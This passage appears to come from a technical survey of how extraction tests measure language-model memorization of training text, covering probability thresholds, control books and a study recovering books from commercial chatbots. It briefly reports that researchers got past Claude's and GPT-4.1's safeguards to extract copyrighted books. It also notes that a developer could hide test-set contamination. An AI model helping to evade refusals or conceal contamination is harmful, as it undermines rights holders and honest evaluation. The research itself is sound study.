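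| Tokens replaced at random | "The · left · · anyone · woken up ·" | Succeeded even with the smallest model and half of the tokens replaced |
| Letters switched between capitals and lower case | "tHe FErry lEft doVER" | Generally succeeded |

Combining replaced tokens with switched capitals also worked, though less often for small models. Larger models generally did better under the same settings. A completion counted as successful if it was more than 90% similar to the true text by edit distance. If the model had to supply half of a 250-token target, up to 12 of the 125 tokens could be wrong. Some completions were exact.

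The training was short. At 32 copies per step, one pass over 2,000 copies takes 63 steps, and most settings needed fewer than 1,000 copies (about 31 steps).

The method with replaced tokens works because the true text is the same in every copy, while the errors vary. If each token has a 50% chance of being replaced, the true token appears at its position in about 500 of 1,000 copies. The random replacements are spread over the whole vocabulary, so hardly any occur twice at that position. A model that learns the most frequent token at each position recovers the original.

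These copies contain short runs of the target but no long ones. With half of the tokens replaced at random, the chance that any 50-token run survives in any of 2,000 copies is about one in three billion. They would still contain around 470 intact ten-token runs, counting overlaps. Liu and colleagues describe a version that replaces tokens at fixed intervals to rule out short runs as well.

General predictability cannot explain the completions. At 3 bits per token, a 125-token passage of ordinary prose carries 375 bits, so the probability of reproducing it by chance is about 10⁻¹¹³. The models produced the text because their fine-tuning data contained its content in a form that an n-gram search would miss. Inferring exposure from the match would have been correct, even though searching the data for long shared runs would have wrongly cleared the developer.

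Making these copies requires the original text, which Liu and colleagues see as the underlying problem. In their view, a better measure of distance between texts would not repair the definition of membership, because the definition does not account for the information used to build the dataset. A dishonest developer could use the same method to train a model on test questions and report no overlap. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not achieve the same effect with naturally occurring data. Excerpts and faulty transcriptions of an article do occur on the web, but a thousand copies with half of the words scrambled would be very rare.

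### Generalization as an explanation for extraction

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that a model can produce a training text because it has learned something general. Their example is the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?", which has a 31-digit answer. A model that can do the arithmetic does not need to have stored the answer, even if the answer was in its training data.

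They call information about a particular dataset "unintended memorization" and knowledge about the process that generates such data "generalization". To separate them, they ask how many bits the tested model saves when it helps to compress a text that a reference model can already predict:

unintended memorization = surprisal under the reference model − the lower of the two models' surprisals

Memorization is the difference in surprisal between two models, with negative values set to zero. If both models can calculate 2¹⁰⁰, the surprisal of the answer is close to zero under each, so the memorization is also close to zero.

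Morris and colleagues trained small models on random token strings, for which generalization is impossible. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters would store up to 28.8 billion bits. Spread over 15 trillion training tokens, that is about 0.1 bits per 50-token passage, whereas ordinary prose of that length carries about 150 bits. The model could therefore store at most about one in 1,600 such passages in full. This is a large extrapolation, since the models in the experiment had no more than 20 million parameters.

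Morris and colleagues then trained models on deduplicated 64-token sequences of web text from FineWeb. They prompted each model with the opening of a sequence and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the rest. For comparison, they ran the same test on 10,000 sequences held out of training. With 32-token prefixes, models trained on very small sets reproduced every training sequence. As the training set grew, the rate fell until it almost exactly equalled the rate for the unseen sequences, which was above zero. They attribute all successful extraction from a sufficiently large deduplicated dataset to generalization.

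Equal rates support that claim for the group as a whole, but they do not show that models memorize nothing from large deduplicated datasets. Morris and colleagues themselves report that a 20-million-parameter model, trained on more text than it could store, still reproduced a whole Japanese passage when given only its first token. The passages the model memorized most were in languages rare in its training data. Such cases can have almost no effect on an average rate.

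The deduplication also limits how far the result applies to commercial models. Prashanth and colleagues found that most of the text Pythia reproduces occurs several times in its training data, and Morris and colleagues had removed this kind of repetition. They caution that their results may not carry over to other datasets, architectures or training methods.

The Wikipedia experiment with OLMo 2 32B, a more realistic model, gave a different result. Greedy decoding reproduced 50-token suffixes from training far more often than suffixes from later entries, and generalization can explain little of that difference. The two findings do not contradict each other, because OLMo 2 32B was far larger and its training data had not gone through the same strict deduplication.

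### The near-duplicate dispute

Cooper and colleagues take both papers to claim that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization, and they object on two grounds. First, they argue that the supposedly unseen sequences had near-duplicates in the training data. Their definition counts near-duplicates as members, so by that definition the models had in effect trained on these sequences. Second, they argue that any claim of extraction depends on a particular procedure and baseline, so one procedure's failure to separate memorization from predictability does not discredit another procedure with a calibrated threshold.

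The near-duplicate objection applies to much of the removal experiment. For example, a copy of the Sixth Amendment that is missing one comma is still essentially the same text, and Liu and colleagues also attribute the model's completion of it to such near-duplicates. They also report that completion and membership largely coincide, and they use "extraction" only for completions that they can confirm were in the training data. They are criticizing the n-gram definition of membership, so the disagreement is narrower than Cooper and colleagues suggest.

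Template text is harder to classify as a member or non-member because the classification depends on how many edits a near-duplicate may contain. The near-duplicates that Liu and colleagues found could differ by up to 19 of 50 tokens, while Cooper and colleagues allow five token edits when they measure near-verbatim extraction from books. One template in the removal experiment advertises an essay-writing service and names the essay's topic twice, so changing the topic can easily take more than five edits. Such a page is a member if 19 edits are allowed, but a non-member that a model can complete if only five are.

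No sensible tolerance would match the altered copies to the original. A 250-token text with half its tokens replaced is about 125 edits from the original, and a rule loose enough to match the two would also match many unrelated texts. The target is therefore a non-member under Cooper and colleagues' definition. If a calibrated test flagged it, the resulting claim would be formally false but right in substance, because the model learned the words from the data.

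The objection applies less certainly to Morris and colleagues' unseen sequences. Removing duplicates still leaves some sequences that share a template, so some of the completions may come from related pages rather than from a general grasp of language, though the average rates cannot show how many.

The argument about procedures holds at any tolerance. Neither paper calibrates a threshold for individual passages, and a completed list of page numbers doesn't show whether a test that uses other lists of page numbers as controls is reliable. A test that used ordinary prose as controls, however, would flag most of the lists and loops that remained after the 5-gram filter.

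### The exact string, its content, or neither

The dispute conflates three questions: whether the exact string was in the training data, whether its content was present in another form, and whether a model could have produced it without either. In every row of the table, the exact string was absent from the training data.

| Experiment | Was the content there in another form? | What the completions establish |
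|---|---|---|
| Removal of exact copies | Yes, in the few cases checked | A model can complete a string from near-duplicates |
| Removal with the 5-gram filter | Partly, as common facts and formats | A model can continue lists and loops without the string |
| Fine-tuning on altered copies | Yes, by design | A model can assemble a long text from damaged copies |
| Morris and colleagues' unseen sequences | Unknown | Some completions need no exact copy |

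These experiments show that a match does not prove the exact string was in the training data. They give much less reason to doubt that the string's content was in the data, because no model in them produced a long, unpredictable passage without having trained on the string or its content.

Deletion is also a poor way to look for such a case, because a researcher would have to find every quotation, paraphrase and inaccurate copy in billions of tokens. Using text written after the model was trained avoids most of that work. Llama 3.1 70B did not come close to reproducing the original prose of the 2025 novel.

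## The probability thresholds that extraction studies use

Most extraction studies fix a rule in advance instead of building new controls for each passage they test. They count a passage as extracted if the model's output, or the passage's generation probability, satisfies the rule. The strictest rule accepts only text that greedy decoding reproduces exactly, while thresholds taken from comparable books accept text so improbable that sampling it would take longer than the age of the universe.

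### An exact match under greedy decoding

The oldest common rule counts a passage as extracted if the model, given the start of the passage (the prefix), reproduces the rest (the suffix) exactly under greedy decoding. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) used 50-token suffixes and prefixes of 50 to 500 tokens, and many later studies kept the 50-token suffix. Google and Meta reported greedy extraction rates for Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.

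The rule can miss text that a model reproduces often. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, gave Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a training text. The true token was the most probable one at each of the next 36 steps, but only the second most probable at the 37th. Greedy decoding took the wrong token there and never returned to the text, so the attempt counted as a failure under the rule. Under top-k sampling with k = 40, the model produces the exact suffix with a probability of 16.2%.

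A suffix that greedy decoding reproduces can still be very unlikely under sampling. If the correct token is the most likely one at each of 50 steps but has a probability of only 50%, greedy decoding reproduces the suffix every time, while sampling reproduces it about once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

### Extraction within a number of attempts

Hayes and colleagues replaced the single greedy attempt with a rule that has two settings, n and p. A suffix counts as extractable if the model would produce it at least once in n attempts with a probability of at least p. If q is the generation probability for one attempt, the condition is

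1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p, or equivalently n ≥ log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)

Each choice of n and p therefore sets a minimum for q:

| Attempts (n) | Required chance of success (p) | Lowest generation probability that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 90% | 2.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 95% | 0.003% |

To check the formula, Hayes and colleagues drew 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched it.

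"Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction" deliberately recommends no values for n, the number of queries, and p, the probability that at least one of them produces the text, because the right choice depends on the harm. A developer might accept easy extraction of a stock phrase but not of a credit card number, because a thief can collect many wrong guesses and check each one elsewhere. A developer can also set n from the number of queries an attacker could afford, or from a limit on queries per user.

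Hayes and colleagues compared the two rules on 10,000 examples from the Enron emails, which are in Pythia's training data. Under the greedy rule, 1.3% of them counted as extracted from Pythia 2.8B. The new rule reached the same rate with about 17 attempts at p = 50%, or about 169 at p = 99.9%. Both settings correspond to a cut-off of about 4% on generation probability, so the greedy rule was roughly as strict as that cut-off for this model, though the two need not select the same emails. By the same calculation, the equivalent cut-off is about 1.5% for Pythia 1B and 5.6% for Pythia 12B.

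The choice of rule can reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy extraction rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size that also trained on the Pile, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate under the new rule at every number of attempts.

With no limit on attempts, the rule becomes too loose, because any suffix with a probability above zero eventually qualifies. The Enron rate levelled off at 9.04% for Pythia 2.8B and 16.07% for Pythia 12B, but these ceilings are not estimates of memorization. In the Wikipedia experiment, Cooper and colleagues found that 10.4% of the 50-token control suffixes had a probability above zero under OLMo 2 32B with top-k sampling, although almost none of the controls contained training text.

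Hayes and colleagues tested for false positives with 10,000 emails from a 2007 spam-filtering dataset outside Pythia's training data. With 500,000 attempts and p = 90%, an email qualifies if the model has at least about a five-in-a-million chance of generating it on each attempt. At this threshold, 0.3% of these emails qualified, compared with 4.4% of the Enron examples. If the two sets are equally predictable, predictability could explain about a fifteenth of the apparent extractions from Enron. They may not be, because people at one company share signatures, disclaimers and subjects that are absent from a general collection.

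### The 0.1% cut-off

In their 2025 study of books, Cooper and colleagues counted a 50-token suffix as extracted if its generation probability was at least 0.1% under top-k sampling with k = 40. This sounds lenient, but it requires the model to predict nearly every token:

0.001^(1/50) ≈ 0.87

The 50 tokens must therefore have a geometric mean probability of about 87%, or an average surprisal of 0.2 bits. At most nine of them can be anything other than the model's first choice, because any other token has a probability of at most one half. Ten such tokens would reduce the product to at most 1/1,024, just below the cut-off.

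A passage exactly at the cut-off appears once in 1,000 attempts on average. A user who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance.

Cooper and colleagues set the cut-off at a value they considered conservative rather than deriving it from a target false-positive rate. They then tested it on books outside the models' training data. They say the results would support a lower cut-off, but that they would want many more such tests before adopting one. Their figures are therefore likely to understate how much the models memorized.

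### Results for 200 books

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3. They drew half of the books at random and chose the other half to include popular titles, obscure titles, and works by authors who were suing Meta.

For each book, they took a window long enough to hold 100 tokens, used the first 50 as the prefix and the next 50 as the suffix, and then moved the window forward by ten characters. *The Great Gatsby*, with 270,870 characters, yields about 27,000 windows. Since 50 tokens are roughly 200 characters, about 20 suffixes contain each character, and a character counts as covered if any of them passes. The windows overlap because outsiders rarely know where a developer divided a book into training sequences, and a model may reproduce a passage from one starting point but not from another a few words away.

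At the 0.1% cut-off, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage was below 2% for most books but above 10% for many. It was about 49.1% for Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* and 96.3% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which are similar in size but come from other developers, had coverage of 3.9% and 5.8% for *The Alchemist*. Within each size class, newer Llama models generally memorized more than older ones.

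Coverage depends heavily on the cut-off, as the results for *Harry Potter* and Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* show:

| Model and book | 1% cut-off | 10% cut-off | 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
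| Llama 1 65B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

A quarter of *Harry Potter* counts as extractable from Llama 1 65B at one probability threshold, and less than a twentieth at another. All three models had trained on both books.

Coverage also depends on prefix length. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, it rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token ones. Low coverage at the usual prefix length may therefore mean that the prompts were too short to elicit text the model has memorized.

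The procedure supplies the true preceding text for every suffix, so high coverage alone does not mean that a user can obtain a whole book. Cooper and colleagues tested this separately by giving Llama 3.1 70B only the opening characters of *Harry Potter*, "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, which keeps several promising continuations at each step, and fed the output back to the model as the next prompt. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so they replaced its stop signal with the next chapter heading. This produced a near-exact copy of the book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They describe the book as an extreme case, unlike most of the others they tested.

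### Tests on books outside the training data

Cooper and colleagues checked the cut-off with the two kinds of non-training text described earlier. When they ran Phi 4 on *We Were Eight Years in Power*, only widely available quotations passed the cut-off. They also ran Llama models on four books published in 2025. In one of them, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the most probable passage of original prose was about 13 orders of magnitude below the cut-off.

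The novel's copyright notice did pass the cut-off. Cooper and colleagues attribute this to the many nearly identical notices in other books, so the notice would be a false positive if someone used the cut-off to decide whether Llama had trained on the novel itself.

These tests are good evidence that original prose rarely reaches 0.1% without exposure. They do not give a false-positive rate, because the researchers chose a few books instead of sampling from a defined population. They also do not show that the same cut-off is safe for contracts, computer code or other text with a lot of shared wording.

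### Near-verbatim matches

An exact-match rule treats a missing space as a complete failure. To correct this, a researcher can add up the probabilities of all outputs that are close enough to the true suffix:

near-verbatim probability = sum of P(output | prefix) over all outputs within the tolerance

In the March 2026 paper on beam search, Cooper and colleagues set the tolerance at five token edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B gives the exact suffix a probability of 14.3%, the slightly different greedy output 14.8%, and a third version 6.7%. These three total 35.8%, and the other close versions that the researchers found bring the total to at least 71.6%. The exact match therefore accounts for at most a fifth of the probability that a user would obtain essentially this passage.

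Nobody can score every close version of a 50-token suffix, because with a 32,000-token vocabulary there are more than a trillion ways to replace up to two of its tokens. Sampling also requires a lot of computation, because a reliable estimate near the 0.1% cut-off takes about 100,000 samples for each passage.

Cooper and colleagues instead adapted beam search to top-k sampling:

1. Start from the prefix and extend it with each of the model's 40 most probable next tokens.
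2. Keep the 20 partial continuations with the highest total probability, and extend each of them in the same way.
3. Repeat until the continuations are 50 tokens long, which leaves up to 800 of them with their exact probabilities.
4. Add up the probabilities of those within five edits of the true suffix.

The total is a lower bound because the search may discard some close versions. The search takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples. It works well for memorized text because almost every token in a passage near the 0.1% cut-off is among the model's most probable next tokens, which are the ones the search explores.

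For OLMo 2 32B and 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, the four combinations of rule and tolerance gave these extraction rates:

| Rule | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Rates for 5,000 later passages stayed near zero at every tolerance from zero to five edits, so predictability does not explain the increase.

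For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, the tolerance added 1,606 windows that the exact rule had missed. In 1,289 of them, the exact suffix had a probability of zero. Trivial differences can cause this, as in one case where the close versions had a combined probability of 77.7% and a typical difference was a single space after a dash. A generation probability of zero is therefore poor evidence that a model has not memorized a passage.

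Allowing edits also makes chance matches more likely, so a study that allows them must score its controls with the same tolerance. This raised the threshold tenfold for one book in the 2026 census described next.

### Four books compared with later books by the same authors

A census uses a threshold derived from a comparable book instead of the 0.1% cut-off. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues paired four Books3 titles with later books by the same authors and scored every window of each book with Llama 3.1 70B. They set each older book's threshold at the highest score in the later book, excluding quotations from older sources, rounded up to the next power of ten.

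Their paper dates the end of Llama 3.1's training data to December 2023, while the earlier study of books gives July 2024. The discrepancy does not affect the census, because the earliest control, Coates's *The Message*, came out in October 2024.

| Book in the training data | Control | Threshold | Bits per token | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* (Dan Brown) | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 1.4 | 68.5% |
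| *The Hunger Games* (Suzanne Collins) | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 1.8 | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* (Ta-Nehisi Coates) | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 1.6 | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* (Joseph Finder) | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | 1.6 | Almost none |

The thresholds are very small because each is a product of 50 token probabilities. A threshold of 10⁻²¹ is 69.8 bits, or 1.4 bits per token, which corresponds to an average token probability of about 38%. At 10⁻²⁷, the average is about 29%. These values are plausible for the most predictable stretch in a novel, given that ordinary prose carries about 3 bits per token. The 0.1% cut-off, at 0.2 bits per token, requires far better prediction than was achieved on any passage of the control authors' own prose.

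Only one window of *Killer Instinct* scored above its threshold, and the rest of the book scored much like its control. This is a useful check on the method because the control was published 19 years after *Killer Instinct*. If that gap alone made older books score higher, many more windows should have scored above the threshold.

### Why the highest control score is not an error rate

The threshold is set so that no window of the control scores above it, but the false-positive rate may still be above zero. Unlike the conformal test, the census does not draw its controls at random from a population. The researchers chose one book by each author, and nobody knows how much the highest score would vary across other books the author might have written.

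The number of windows overstates the precision of the estimate. The 2025 novel in the earlier study has about 62,000 windows, but they do not support a rate of 1 in 62,000 because they overlap. Neighbouring suffixes share about 95% of their characters, and only about 3,000 suffixes of that length fit into the book without overlapping. Even those come from one story with one cast, so they are not independent.

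Another non-training passage, the highest-scoring one from *Great Big Beautiful Life*, reached a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ with prefixes of at least 200 tokens. That is 100,000 times the highest of the four thresholds in the census. The census used 50-token prefixes, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a different control or prompt could move a threshold by several orders of magnitude.

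Most of the coverage remained when Cooper and colleagues multiplied each threshold by 100,000. It fell from 68.5% to 55.6% for *The Da Vinci Code*, from 53.3% to 46.4% for *The Hunger Games*, and from 31.3% to 28.4% for *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The stricter threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* is 10⁻¹⁶, so more than half of the book still scores above the best passage of the 2025 novel.

A few unusually predictable passages could not produce such coverage. A systematic difference between the books is a more serious concern. For example, reviews, study guides and fan pages about *The Hunger Games* could make its text easier to predict even for a model that had not trained on the novel. The Brown and Collins controls reduce this problem because they belong to the same series as the older books and share some characters with them. *Killer Instinct* is a weaker control for this problem because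 the web presumably contains much less writing about it.

Removing quotations also affects the results. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and leaving those lines in would have raised the threshold enough to hide most of the memorization. Cooper and colleagues used the AI model Claude to search for the sources of high-scoring passages, and a person verified each one before removing it. A mistake would matter more here than in a test with thousands of controls, because removing one passage of the author's own prose could lower the threshold.

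They left quotations in the older books because they wanted to measure each book as a whole. Some of the 31.3% for *We Were Eight Years in Power* is therefore quoted from other people, including the verses and speeches that Phi 4 also reproduced.

### Why the Wikipedia threshold is so much higher

The Wikipedia test with 50-token suffixes had a threshold of 8.9 × 10⁻⁶, about 16 orders of magnitude above the highest book threshold. Per token, the thresholds correspond to 0.34 bits for Wikipedia and 1.4 bits for *The Da Vinci Code*. The difference of about 1.06 bits per token compounds to a factor of about 10¹⁶ over 50 tokens.

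Several differences in method should have made the book thresholds higher, not lower. The census used the highest control score instead of the fifth-highest, taken from far more windows. It also used a larger model. Llama 3.1 70B had a higher threshold than the 8-billion-parameter version for all four pairs, as we would expect if larger models predict unfamiliar prose better.

Two explanations remain. The first is that Wikipedia entries about species, sports seasons or villages often follow templates, so a few are very easy to continue, while a novel contains little stock wording outside its front matter and quotations. The second is that the Wikipedia controls still included older text, which held ten of the highest positions, whereas the census removed such text before setting its thresholds. Cooper and colleagues did not measure how much each contributes. The models also differ in their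 training data and tokenizers, so the figures do not isolate the effect of genre.

### Memorized text that sampling cannot reach

A passage can score above its control and still be impossible to obtain in practice. The number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of one exact copy is roughly three divided by the generation probability:

| Generation probability | Attempts needed | Time at 1,000 attempts per second |
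|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | about 3,000 | 3 seconds |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | about 100,000 | under 2 minutes |
| 10⁻²¹ | about 3 × 10²¹ | about 95 billion years |

Cooper and colleagues propose two conditions for calling a passage "extractably memorized". Its score must exceed the threshold from a matched comparison, and a user must be almost certain to obtain it within a realistic number of attempts. They illustrate the second condition with a required 95% chance of success within 100,000 attempts.

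By this standard, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word, although 68.5% of the book shows evidence of memorization. The difference, 56.2% of the book, is text that the model predicts much better than it predicts the control, but not well enough for anyone to sample it.

If up to five token edits are allowed, 18.7% of the book is reachable within 100,000 attempts. With an enormous number of attempts, this figure rises to only 51.5%, below the 68.5% for exact copies. The true near-verbatim figure must be at least 68.5%, since exact copies also count as near-verbatim. The estimate is too low because beam search gives only a lower bound and misses many improbable passages, while researchers can compute the probability of an exact copy directly.

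The budget of 100,000 applies to each prefix separately, and the user must already have the 50 tokens that come before each passage. Someone without the book would also have no way to tell which of the 100,000 outputs was correct. The 12.3% therefore measures what the model can produce under test conditions, and doesn't mean a reader could easily recover an eighth of the novel.

Beam search can extract text with less compute than random sampling. Cooper and colleagues ran it on the same book, using about as much compute per window as 20 samples. Its 800 outputs per window included exact copies covering 10.4% of the book and close copies covering 17.1%. The most probable output for each window alone covered 6.1% and 13.6%, respectively. Some of the recovered passages, covering 1.8% of the book exactly and 2.3% with edits, would not have appeared within 100,000 samples. A generation probability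 therefore indicates how many random samples are needed to extract a passage, but a search that uses the model's probabilities may need far fewer attempts.

### Why one threshold cannot suit every text

A fixed probability becomes stricter as the suffix gets longer. The table shows what the 0.1% cut-off requires at different lengths.

| Suffix length | Bits per token | Average token probability |
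|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 1.0 | 50% |
| 50 tokens | 0.2 | 87% |
| 100 tokens | 0.1 | 93% |
| 500 tokens | 0.02 | 98.6% |

The cut-off is far too lenient at 10 tokens and too strict at 500. In the Wikipedia experiment, a 10-token suffix needed a probability above 95% to keep the false-positive rate at 0.1%. If a model reproduced 500 tokens at the rate measured for the *Gatsby* suffix, 0.03 bits per token, the whole passage would have a probability of about 0.003% and fail. Each 50-token piece would have a probability of about 35% and pass, even though the longer match is much stronger evidence against chance.

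Fixing the average per token does not solve the problem either. With an average of 0.2 bits per token, a 10-token suffix can pass with a probability of only 25%, far below the 95% that the Wikipedia controls required.

The 0.1% cut-off is also too lenient for some kinds of text and stricter than necessary for others. The copyright notice of a book that Llama had never trained on passed it, but for the novels in the census, the cut-off was at least 18 orders of magnitude above the level that the control authors' own prose reached.

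A threshold also does not carry over from one model to another. For *We Were Eight Years in Power*, the threshold was 10⁻²⁴ with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 10⁻³⁶ with the 8-billion-parameter version. Using the larger model's threshold for the smaller one would miss some of the text the smaller model memorized, while using the smaller model's threshold for the larger one would count some ordinary prose as memorized.

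All of these thresholds for 50-token passages lead to the same conclusion about a passage of original fiction with a probability of 35%. They lead to different conclusions about passages with probabilities between 10⁻²¹ and 0.1%, which make up most of the memorized text in *The Da Vinci Code*. Claims about such passages can't be confirmed by drawing samples, so those claims depend on how well the control matches the book.

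## Closed models and evidence in court

To apply any of these thresholds, a researcher needs the probability of every token in a passage. Anyone can compute those probabilities for a model with downloadable weights, but many lawsuits concern models that companies offer only as a service. An outside examiner can prompt these models but usually has to judge from the replies alone whether a match could be chance.

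### What an outside examiner lacks

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from four commercial models. The services did not provide token probabilities. The researchers could set the temperature to zero, which in principle amounts to greedy decoding, but could not run beam search. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later fulfilled an identical one. Chatbots also tend to answer a prompt instead of continuing it, so the usual test with a prefix and a suffix generally fails even for memorized text.

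The training data were secret and the services could change at any time, so Ahmed and colleagues confined their experiments to one month, from mid-August to mid-September 2025. By the end of November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the four models, was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface. A model can also be withdrawn during a lawsuit, as in the Munich case discussed below, where OpenAI removed one of the two disputed models from its German chatbot five months before the hearing.

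Some services supply probabilities. According to the Munich judgment, users of OpenAI's programming interface can request the log-probabilities that the model computes before temperature and sampling are applied. If the model reproduces a passage, an examiner can add these values to get the log-probability of the whole passage. But if a service reports them only for text that the model has generated, an examiner can't get the probability of a passage that the model doesn't generate.

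### What repeated attempts can show

An examiner without token probabilities can send the same prompt many times and count the matches. Even a count of zero is informative. If the generation probability is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit for p at 95% confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

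| Attempts without a match | Upper limit for the probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |

An examiner needs about 3,000 failed attempts to generate a passage to show that its probability is below the 0.1% cut-off. Sampling cannot practically test the far lower thresholds taken from comparable books, so it misses most of the memorized text that token probabilities revealed in *The Da Vinci Code*.

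The limit assumes independent attempts on an unchanged system. If a model at temperature zero gives the same reply a thousand times, the examiner has in effect made one attempt. The limit also applies to the service as a whole:

chance of seeing the text = chance that the model generates it × chance that the service delivers it

If a filter blocks every long match, the examiner counts zero however often the model generates the passage.

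One match in 1,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.0025% to 0.56%, at 95% confidence. A single match may still be enough to determine whether it was chance, even if the examiner can't tell whether the true rate is one in a thousand or one in ten thousand. At the assumed 3 bits per token, a 50-token passage of ordinary prose carries 150 bits, so a model without exposure to it has a chance of at most about 10⁻⁴⁰ of producing it in 100,000 attempts.

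### Using the longest match as a score

The conformal test described earlier works with any score, so an examiner can replace the generation probability with the length of the longest passage an output shares with the text. The controls would be texts published after the model's training cutoff. If a book has a longer match than each of 19 suitable control books, its p-value is 1/20, or 5%. The examiner has to use the same number of prompts for every book and collect a similar amount of output for each.

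An examiner can also fix a minimum length in advance and check whether any control reaches it. The same formula then applies, with control texts counted instead of attempts. If no control reaches the minimum, it takes 59 controls to show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. These figures assume the controls are independent draws from the relevant kind of text.

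### Thirteen books and four commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 on thirteen books. Eleven of the books are under copyright in the United States, and *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* are in the public domain. The researchers mostly chose titles that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, so their results do not represent books in general.

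The researchers gave each model a short piece of a book's opening, usually from its first sentence or two, and asked it to continue word for word. If the reply contained an unbroken match with at least 60% of the book's next few words, they repeatedly asked the model to go on, without giving it any more of the book. Gemini and Grok complied with the first request, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers got past their safeguards.

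To measure the result, Ahmed and colleagues compared the combined output with the book in three steps:

1. Find the longest run of words that the two texts share, and repeat the search in the text before and after it. The matches have to occur in the same order in both texts.
2. Join neighbouring runs if no more than two words separate them, and discard any block with fewer than 20 matching words.
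3. Join the remaining blocks if no more than ten words separate them, and discard any with fewer than 100 matching words.

Both joining steps also require the gaps in the two texts to be nearly equal in length. The share recovered is the number of matching words in the final blocks divided by the number of words in the book. Words inside the gaps do not count, so a block of 100 words contains 100 matching words, though not necessarily in a row.

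The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share recovered | 95.8% | 4.0% | 76.8% | 70.3% |
| Longest block, in words | 6,658 | 821 | 9,070 | 6,337 |
| Requests to continue | 480 | 31 | 171 | 52 |
| Cost of those requests | $119.97 | $1.37 | $2.44 | $8.16 |

Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% or less. None of the models got past the first request for *The Duchess War*, a romance by Courtney Milan.

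A low percentage can still be a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is about 3,200 words, and Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700. The measure also misses passages that a model reproduces out of order. However, the figures mostly come from the single run that recovered the most text, and the settings differed between models. They show what was possible under those settings and are not a ranking of the models.

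### The argument from length and fidelity

The researchers infer that the books were in the training data, which they could not check directly. They argue that memorization is by far the most plausible explanation because the prompts contained very little of each book, the requests to continue gave no guidance about its contents, and the matches were long and nearly exact. Their minimum match length of 100 words is well above the roughly 38 words that extraction studies usually require.

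A rough calculation supports them. One hundred words are about 135 tokens, which carry about 143 bits at 1.06 bits per token, the rate for the most predictable original passage in the 2025 novel that Cooper and colleagues tested. An output and a book of 100,000 words each have about ten billion pairs of starting points where a match could occur, but this offsets only 33 bits. The remaining 110 bits correspond to a chance of about 10⁻³³. Nobody has measured how much easier the permitted gaps make a match, but a block of several thousand words leaves a very large margin for them.

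This calculation does not cover legal boilerplate, lists or a famous poem quoted in a novel. It also uses a rate measured on Llama, and a newer model may predict fiction better.

The study's control adds much less evidence. Ahmed and colleagues tried the same first request with *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published digitally on 31 July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. Every model failed, as expected. But one control without a match is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-positive rate of up to 95%, and four models tested on the same book are not four independent controls. The test also ended at the first request, so it never reached the 100-word rule. The models failed in the same way on *The Duchess War*, which came out in 2012 and is in Books3, a common source of training text. A failure at this stage therefore does not distinguish new books from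 old ones.

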